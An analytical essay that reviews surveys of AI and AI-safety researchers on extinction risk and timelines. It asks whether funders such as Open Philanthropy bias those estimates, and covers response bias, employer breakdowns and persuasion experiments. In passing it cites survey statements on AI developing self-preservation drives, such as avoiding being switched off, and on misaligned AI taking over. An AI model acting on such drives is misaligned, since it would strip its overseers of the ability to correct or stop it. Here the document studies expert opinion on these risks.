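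With a response rate of 15%, worried people could easily be overrepresented. To limit this, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, though it included some of the researchers' names and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different combinations of logos (the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts or none). Before reminders, 8% or 9% of recipients replied to each combination. AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation as she went along. The trial also did not include Open Philanthropy's name or measure whether a logo changed people's answers.

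For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference between the groups was in employment, with industry researchers only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This difference is relevant to a study of funding because many industry researchers depend on AI companies for their pay. Correcting for it would barely change the median probability estimate for extinction or disempowerment, which was 5% in both industry and academia.

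Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. They made up only about a tenth of either group, which limits their effect on the total. People in Asia also replied less often, at 84% of the average rate. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. Correcting for region would therefore make the reference group look slightly more worried.

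None of these checks can detect whether, among otherwise similar people, those with certain opinions were more likely to reply, and even a small bias of this kind would move the median. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the true median would be below 5% if people with that view were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else. Reply rates for women and for industry researchers differed from those of their colleagues by at least that much. The broader finding is less sensitive to this bias. If people at 5% or above were twice as likely to reply, about 27% of the profession would still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

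Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. In the worst case, all of them would have put the risk below 5%, and the share at 5% or above would fall from 58% to 49%. But they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction, so most of them probably left for other reasons.

AI Impacts has a stronger argument that enthusiasm for the subject did not produce the 5% median. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a topic is unlikely to have joined a survey because of it. This argument does not cover people who stayed away because they dislike the subject, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Only 12 did, which is too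 few to estimate anything, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

### Two numbers that were probably swapped

Grace and colleagues report the share of each group that gave more than a 10% chance to the best and worst outcomes. The 71% reported for people who had thought a lot about AI's social effects is inconsistent with that group's median of 5%, probably because of a simple mistake.

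| | Had thought very little or a little (621 people) | Had thought a lot or a great deal (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% for an extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| More than 10% for an extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict. In another table in the same paper, the median for people who had thought more is 15%, so at least half of them must have been above 10%, and the reported 41% is too low.

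The 71% is also inconsistent with the results for the whole sample. By the printed figures, about 1,000 people in the two groups gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%, but only about 1,030 people in the entire survey gave it 10% or more. If both figures were right, fewer than 30 of the roughly 970 respondents who had given the matter a moderate amount of thought (about 3%) would have done so, compared with 34% of those who had barely thought about it.

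The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the 41% and the 71%. If they are switched back, 41% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, and the two groups average 38.5%, close to the 38% for the whole survey. The preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same figures, and its caption describes the same difference, so any mistake happened before January 2024. In its 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts describes the estimates of people who had thought a lot as "similar and somewhat higher", which fits 41% much better than 71%. The anonymised data are public, and AI Impacts announced in December 2024 that it had also released its analysis code, so anyone could settle the question quickly.

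The two groups' medians on the extinction questions, 9% and 5%, differ much less than the 71% would suggest. In log-odds, the difference is about a third of the distance from 5% to the summit's 25%. The correction matters for the question of funding because someone who relied on the 71% could argue that studying AI risk makes any researcher very worried, whoever pays them, and that funding therefore explains little of their worry.

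### Whether the sponsor predicts the result

If sponsors biased survey results, similar questions should get different answers in surveys run by different organisers. Of the several other surveys that Grace and colleagues review, the closest to the AI Impacts surveys is one that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. They asked authors from two of the same conferences about the long-run effects of HLMI, with the same five outcomes, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys with published results.

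The difference between 2% and 5% is not small, since in log-odds it is about half the difference between 5% and 25%. The organisers' outlook probably doesn't explain it, because Zhang and her colleague Allan Dafoe had both co-authored the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Two surveys with overlapping teams and nearly the same question can evidently differ by more than many plausible funding effects.

The polling firm Generation Lab, working with the news site Axios and Syracuse University, surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023. Of these, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, which is famous for its estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. The two surveys roughly agree on their most similar questions, although the AI Impacts survey had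 money from the funding network and the other had a news organisation behind it.

This suggests that a sponsor's influence, if any, is more on which questions are asked than on how people answer them. The same people would produce a reassuring headline if asked a general question about optimism and an alarming one if asked for the probability of extinction. AI Impacts also asked half its respondents about 11 more specific worries, and 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Journalists could have led with that figure, but the January 2024 headlines that Scientific American describes were about the 5%.

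Other surveys are harder to use. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked computational linguistics researchers whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. But one respondent could take "plausibly" to mean a 1% chance and another 30%, and only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than the AI Impacts one, but its response rate was 4%, and the organisers seem to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, according to AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey. With such a low response rate, any difference between its results and AI Impacts' could easily come from who chose to answer, regardless of who funded each survey.

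Sponsorship also can't explain changes within the AI Impacts series. The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the 2022 survey, but respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

### Newer evidence

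The reference group's estimates are now three years old. AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that results from its 2024 survey, which would replace them, were coming soon, but by May 2026 they had not appeared on the blog where it publishes its work.

The best recent figures on timelines come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence. The organisers defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of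 the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates aren't directly comparable to the AI Impacts survey's 2047 because they leave out the chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including the experts' 20% chance of that moves their overall 50% date to about 2057, since they gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if it happens.

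That is surprisingly late, since AI had improved a lot since 2023 and LEAP's definition should be easier to meet than HLMI. It excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. LEAP's experts may be more cautious than conference authors, as the panel includes economists and policy researchers. They were also forecasting when a majority of the panel will agree that the system exists, which could be years after it is built. The panel's caution has already made its forecasts somewhat less accurate on narrower questions. Its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. A model matched that score on one recent set of problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

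LEAP's method of asking panellists to predict one another's answers has also caused confusion. In an earlier round, the organisers asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out the mistake. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and still think there was almost no chance of rapid progress. The institute has since corrected its report.

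In LEAP's 2026 round, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. This is only a rough indication of their views on risk because, as with the Generation Lab poll of professors, a respondent could give that answer and still put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%.

LEAP's greatest advantage is that it surveys the same people more than once. In summer 2025 and again in 2026, its organisers asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Most respondents moved by no more than one level. A study of grantees' views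 before and after a grant would have to allow for this kind of drift, since people in a fast-changing field can change their minds within nine months even if their funders stay the same.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI automating its own development would lead to explosive growth. AI Impacts had found no difference between industry and academia in median risk estimates, but it asked a different question, and its "industry" group included people at any company. Scientists at the leading companies may see unreleased models that academics don't, and they may own shares that would gain from the belief that such growth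 is coming. Either could explain the difference in scepticism, and the interviews can't separate the two explanations.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and they found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement. People who write such papers are unusually likely to take the idea seriously. Ten more came through interviewees' recommendations and contacts made at MATS, the training programme that Coefficient Giving has helped to fund. Field and colleagues also list MATS as their affiliation, so the funding network was involved in both choosing the interviewees and doing the research.

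## Surveys of AI safety researchers, broken down by employer

Surveys of AI safety researchers are far smaller than surveys of machine learning authors, and they rarely record who pays the respondents. One exception is a two-question survey that Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran in May 2021. He removed the names and published every answer in a spreadsheet, along with the respondent's employer if they had given one, so readers can compare estimates by employer.

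### Two questions about a worse future

Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people, and 44 replied (38%). He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics at five organisations: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy.

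Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was too little technical safety research by humanity, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. For the first question, Bensinger suggested imagining a world in which ten thousand top researchers had 200 years to work on the problem before human-level AI arrived, and estimating how likely our future was to be drastically worse than that world's.

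Someone who expects companies to ignore good safety research could give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient. Across all respondents, the first question had a mean of 30% and a median of 20%, and the second had a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. The comparison between employers relies mainly on the second question because it is closer to what people usually mean by existential risk from AI.

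Neither question mentions extinction, and Bensinger deliberately left "drastically" vague. In the forum discussion, he said he would count the loss of 10% of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe. Another reader pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord's definition requires the loss of most of that potential. A respondent using Bensinger's threshold could reasonably give a higher probability than one using Ord's.

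### Estimates by employer

| Employer | Answers | Mean, first question | Mean, second question | Median, second question | Range, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 43% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 15% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 26% | 2–30% |
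| None given | 16 | 33% | 45% | 35% | 3–95% |

(A seventeenth person without a stated employer gave ranges instead of single numbers.)

The least worried MIRI respondent gave 66% on the second question, while the most worried of the 22 people at the other named employers gave 63%. If employers had been randomly reassigned among these 27 people, the chance of MIRI getting the five highest answers would have been about 1 in 80,000. The type of work doesn't explain the difference either. All five MIRI respondents did technical safety research, but the ten technical researchers at CHAI, FHI and OpenAI had a mean answer of 29%.

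The differences among the other four employers are much less certain. Outside MIRI, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The difference between a group of four and a group of six therefore has a standard error of about 12 points, so the 15-point difference between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI could easily be chance. CHAI's mean of 39% comes from only two people, who answered 15% and 63%.

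Respondents' comments show that these means are sensitive to how people read the question. One person at FHI answered 50% to the second question but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer might be 15%. Another at FHI answered 56%, or 38% on a literal reading. Using their alternative answers would lower FHI's mean from 27% to 21.5%, which is almost the same as OpenAI's.

Non-response is a bigger problem for the MIRI result. Bensinger invited 17 people from MIRI, but only five respondents named it as their employer. If the other 12 would have averaged 28%, like the respondents at the other named employers, MIRI's true mean would be 43%. That is an extreme assumption, but the survey can't rule it out. Bensinger also had the respondents' names before he removed them, so those from MIRI were giving their estimates to a colleague whose views they probably knew.

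### Every named employer had the donor's money

To test for a funding effect, one would want at least one employer without money from the funding network. The spreadsheet doesn't have one.

| Organisation | Open Philanthropy grants up to 2021, $ million | Sign of how much it depended on them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30.0 | Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 |
| FHI | 20.0 | No figure for its share of the budget |
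| CHAI | 17.7 | Launch grant could cover over half of planned first-year spending |
| MIRI | 14.6 | About 60% of predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021 |

MIRI's dependence is the best documented. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $2.65 million in 2019. It gave another $7.7 million in 2020, and says a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Together with what remained of the 2019 money, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of what MIRI (2020) expected to spend. In the same announcement, MIRI thanked two smaller effective altruist funders for another $400,000, so the 60% slightly understates how much it relied on donors with similar concerns.

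Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant of $5.6 million over five years to launch CHAI, or about $1.1 million a year. Stuart Russell, the centre's founder, expected to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in the first year. He had some other research money, but most of it was already committed. Open Philanthropy knew of no one else likely to provide substantial funding soon, so CHAI depended heavily on its grant when the centre opened. Open Philanthropy later gave CHAI another $200,000 for students and postdocs. In January 2021 it renewed its support with $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy updated that figure in 2024, so it may be higher than the original commitment.

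Open Philanthropy lists several grants to FHI, with their amounts. The largest, from July 2018, was for up to £13.4 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. It covered biosecurity as well as AI, so it may have funded the posts of only some of the FHI staff who answered Bensinger's survey.

OpenAI received the most money but probably depended on it least by 2021. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017 and held a board seat there for a few years. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that Microsoft put in $1 billion two years after the grant. The grant was 3% of that amount.

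No respondent named DeepMind as their employer. It was the obvious candidate for an unfunded group, since it belongs to Google. Some of its staff may be among the 17 people who named no employer, along with former OpenAI staff and perhaps more people from MIRI. The survey can therefore compare only groups that depend on funding to different degrees.

A critic could find some support in that comparison, since MIRI, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, gave the highest estimates, and OpenAI, which by then had much more money from elsewhere, gave the lowest. But Open Philanthropy's own staff depended on it for their entire salaries, and their mean estimate was 35%, less than half of MIRI's. A MIRI researcher who wanted to agree with the funder would have had to lower their estimate. MIRI had also been warning about AI for more than a decade before its first grant in 2016, which Open Philanthropy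 made despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda.

Grantees may gain, up to a point, from making the problem sound large, whatever the funder's staff believe. But a donor who puts the risk at 35% already has ample reason to fund work on it, and it is hard to see what a grantee would gain by saying 80%.

### A difference larger than the one in dispute

The disputed gap between machine learning authors (5%) and safety leaders (25%) is 20 percentage points, or 1.8 in log-odds. In Bensinger's survey, the median estimate was 15% at FHI and 70% at MIRI, a gap of 55 points, or 2.6 in log-odds. Both organisations had received many millions of dollars from the same donor.

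Something other than the donor's money must therefore be able to cause very large differences between groups of researchers. The most likely causes are who each organisation attracts and what its staff hear from one another. If these can cause a 55-point gap between two grantees, they could also cause a 20-point gap between safety researchers and the rest of the profession.

Funding may still affect estimates, because comparisons among grantees can't detect an effect that all of them share. If grants had raised everyone's estimate by 10 points, for example, MIRI's respondents would have gone from 60% to 70% and FHI's from 5% to 15%, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The data do count against the cruder claim that the donor's money makes its recipients agree with one another or with the donor.

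The result also depends heavily on MIRI. Without its five respondents, the employers' means range from 21% to 39%. That spread is a little smaller than the gap in dispute and could mostly be due to chance.

### A similar survey with a much lower answer

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance about existential risk, and 75 replied (56%). Their mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 23%, and the median was 10%.

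The 2020 estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the 2020 question counted misuse and wars that AI helped to cause, while his second question covered only AI that fails to do what its deployers intend. The 2020 survey also asked respondents to divide the risk among scenarios, and the median respondent put half of it on three in which misaligned AI takes over or people gradually lose influence to AI. On that basis, the 2020 mean for the risk covered by Bensinger's second question would be roughly 12%, compared with 40% in his survey.

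After Bensinger posted his results, he and one of the people behind the 2020 survey discussed why the two surveys' results were so different. Part of the difference came from who took part. MIRI employees were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, but only 1 of 43 in 2020. Giving MIRI its 2020 weight in Bensinger's data would lower the mean among people with a named employer from 37% to 29%, which removes more than half of the difference from the 2020 mean of 23%. The gap between the medians would shrink much less, since the median was still 26% among Bensinger's respondents at the other four employers.

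The two surveys also recruited from partly different organisations. The 2020 survey went to four of the same ones, but it left out OpenAI and DeepMind and included Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and several smaller groups that work on policy or on catastrophic risks in general. It was aimed at people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk. Bensinger thought this could bring in someone who worked mainly on biosecurity but had once spent a day carefully estimating AI risk, while his own criteria would favour alignment researchers who had never tried to forecast the risk.

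The form of the question probably mattered too. Bensinger asked people to write down a probability. The 2020 survey offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10%, but only two above 90%. Bensinger observed that such a list makes low answers seem normal. The organiser of the 2020 survey added that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though Bensinger intended them to mean much the same. People who had followed an earlier forum argument about AI risk may also have been influenced by it, or by knowing that Bensinger thought the risk was high.

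No one can say how much each of these contributed. But in two surveys of overlapping groups, nine months apart, the median rose from 10% in 2020 to 30% in 2021. At the 2026 summit it was 25%. The 2021 result makes it very hard to defend the claim that safety researchers became more worried as the funding grew, which the 2020 and 2026 medians alone might suggest.

The 2020 survey might allow a better comparison of employers than Bensinger's, since it reached a wider range of organisations and 43 respondents named their employer. Its organisers published only an abbreviated version, without results by employer, and offered the full results on request.

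The organisers did report two other findings that bear on funding. When asked to imagine that people sympathetic to effective altruism and similar movements stopped investing and working in AI safety and governance, respondents put the risk at a mean of 32% and a median of 25%. Comparing this median with the one for the real world suggests that they thought the community's future work would cut the risk by more than half. They may be right, but people who wanted to think their jobs mattered would believe the same thing. The other finding is that 69% had lowered their estimate for the best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI rapidly takes over the world, since their first year in the field. This goes against the idea that people simply grow more alarmed the longer they stay in the field, though the organisers caution that some may just have come to think that other catastrophes would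 happen first.

### What people say in private

If grantees exaggerate the risk to please a funder, their confidential estimates should be lower than their public ones. The discussion of Bensinger's 2021 survey contains a little evidence of the opposite. A reader who kept a database of published estimates ranked the survey's results about fourth highest of roughly 15. Before seeing the results, the reader had predicted a median of 6% on the first question, but the actual median was 20%.

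Several people in the discussion suspected that researchers give lower numbers in public to avoid sounding like cranks. One had noticed themselves giving uncharacteristically low figures to people who might be put off by a high chance of powerful AI arriving within ten years. If this is common, concern for reputation lowers estimates, and it may influence researchers more than any pressure from a funder.

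The evidence for this is thin. The database's keeper pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation. Bensinger had also misjudged his colleagues' views in the opposite direction. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk similar to the one in his first question above 10%, but 58% of the respondents from those organisations who worked on safety or strategy did so.

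### The 2026 summit

The February 2026 summit survey is the most recent survey of people in AI safety. Its published risk estimates varied widely, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the estimates lay between 14% and 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave at least 70%.

The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, which was also the median among machine learning authors in 2023. As far as the published answers show, nobody who answered at the summit shared the lower estimates held by half of the profession. Selection would produce this pattern. In the earlier example of a field that only people above 10% enter, a standard deviation of 2.25 gives a median of 28%, with the middle half between 17% and 51%. This matches the summit results surprisingly well for such a simple model, which shows that selection alone could have produced them. However, a model in which people joined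 with ordinary views and became worried later could be made to fit just as well.

"Disempowerment" also meant different things to different attendees. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore can't be read as the attendees' estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

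When the results appeared on the forum, one commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, and then polled them and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The commenter estimated that the cluster represents perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

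The organiser who replied accepted that the invitations favoured certain views, but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. He was less persuaded that the memos had influenced the answers. Some people took the survey after reading them, but he thought it likely, without having full data, that many had answered first. The organisers had highlighted a few memos at the start and later ranked the memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones ranked low.

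The complaint about the memos mainly concerns the part of the survey on priorities, since a few memos seem less likely to have changed a risk estimate that someone had held for years. The commenter's example was a set of widely read memos on humans using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, and 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that problem. Respondents leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional worry. People exaggerating that worry to attract money would be unlikely to answer this way, although some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which case more for one problem meant less for another.

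The complaint about invitations is more serious for the 25% figure. A second commenter listed five groups that care about AI risk but fall outside the favoured cluster, including people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of the five had been decently represented. The direction of any bias is unclear, because more people from MIRI would presumably have raised the median, while more academics would probably have lowered it. The published results don't include employers or funders, so no one can use them to repeat the 2021 comparison.

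### Why 2033 and 2047 are not 14 years apart

The summit attendees' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. Their answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. The machine learning authors in the 2023 survey gave 2047 for HLMI. Because the two surveys used different terms, the 14-year gap may not be due only to a difference between safety leaders and everyone else.

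Much of the gap could come from the form of the summit's question, which named a probability and asked for a year. The 2023 respondents who were asked in this form gave a 50% chance by 2040, well before the combined date of 2047. Comparing similar questions therefore cuts the gap to about seven years.

The summit's definition set a threshold of 90% of jobs, which was also easier to meet than HLMI. Some attendees said that even this threshold had pushed their dates back because so many jobs involve physical work, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. An attendee might easily have added several years if the definition had also required the last few tasks.

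The surveys were also more than two years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly, and the authors' date had already moved a long way between 2022 and 2023. If asked again in February 2026, they might have given a date close to the summit's, but no published survey shows whether they would have.

The LEAP experts are better matched in time, since they answered within three months of the safety leaders. Their overall 50% date was about 2057, for a definition that left out physical work. News about AI in those three months can't explain the 24-year difference between the two groups. LEAP's requirement that most of the panel agree probably added some years, but it seems unlikely to have added more than 20. Safety leaders therefore probably have earlier timelines than other experts.

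Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25, so differences in dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. A funder could therefore lead its grantees to expect AGI sooner without raising their risk estimates much, so a study of funding effects would have to measure timelines and risk estimates separately.

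## Whether exposure to the arguments changes estimates

Safety researchers have usually read the case for AI risk, while many other machine learning researchers haven't. If that explains why their estimates differ, exposing the others to the same arguments should narrow the gap. Researchers have tried exposing people to the arguments through five-minute passages, an evening's talk, a four-month tournament and eight weeks of paid argument. Only the passages were tested in a randomised experiment.

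### Five minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a summer research programme. Field was also a fellow there, and the fellowship funded the study.

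Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean answers to five of them were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
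| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Every mean for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered, and the industry means are consistent with 14 respondents. The 1.7-point difference between safety researchers and academics on the first statement is still about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But seven people, most of them from one fellowship, can't represent a field. The fellowship also chooses its fellows and brings them together for a summer, so their agreement could come from selection or from their influence on each other as easily as from what they have read.

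The groups disagreed much less about self-preservation, although it is a central premise of the case for AI risk. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that such drives would emerge. Many outsiders apparently accept this part of the argument without having studied it, and still think the risks are overstated.

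People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of this weak relationship could come from the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.19 even if knowing the term made no difference within any group. Among the other respondents, people who were already worried had more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlation can't establish Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

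The randomised part of Field's survey could have shown whether exposure to the arguments changes estimates. Each respondent read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, explained why AI might not do what people want. Another came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The control was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Answers moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but Field found no clear effect, and results were similar across the passages.

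Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews, but a simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If people's answers before and after correlated at 0.8, a comparison of two such groups would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 points, which is more than a third of the gap between safety researchers and academics. The experiment could easily have missed even a very persuasive passage, such as one that closed a quarter of that gap in five minutes. Respondents had also rated the same statements a few minutes earlier, and some may have repeated their answers to be consistent.

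A fixed passage can't answer a reader's particular objection. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph. A person making the case could have replied, and replies seem to matter in other subjects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which AI models offered people evidence tailored to their own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell substantially, and the change lasted. But conspiracy theories may be easier to argue against, because they usually rest on checkable claims about past events.

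### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

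| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' estimates changed most, as one would expect if hearing the arguments for the first time changes people's minds. People who already knew the subject had little new to hear. But the study had no comparison group that went to a different talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. They gave their second answers just after the event, when some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study.

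Even taken at face value, the effect is too small to explain the gap between machine learning authors and safety leaders. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before Soares spoke. Near 50%, a rise of 12 points is about half a unit of log-odds, and the same shift would raise a 5% estimate to only 8%.

Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about AI risk did not give significantly higher estimates than people who had heard little. This is only weak evidence against the shared-reading explanation, because of who attends such a talk. An event with that title attracts worried people, including some who have read almost nothing about AI risk, while people who have read the arguments and dismissed them are likely to stay away.

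### Four months of paid persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. According to the recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), participants had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The pay was between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how engaged and accurate they were. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams and wrote explanations meant to change other people's minds.

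Because it is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, the institute tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. This gave everyone a reason to understand the other side, even if they disagreed with it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants in its tournament changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, a broader category, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The extinction medians differed by 2.1 in log-odds, slightly more than the gap between machine learning authors (5%) and safety leaders (25%).

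Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had methodically weighed evidence as probability theory prescribes. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

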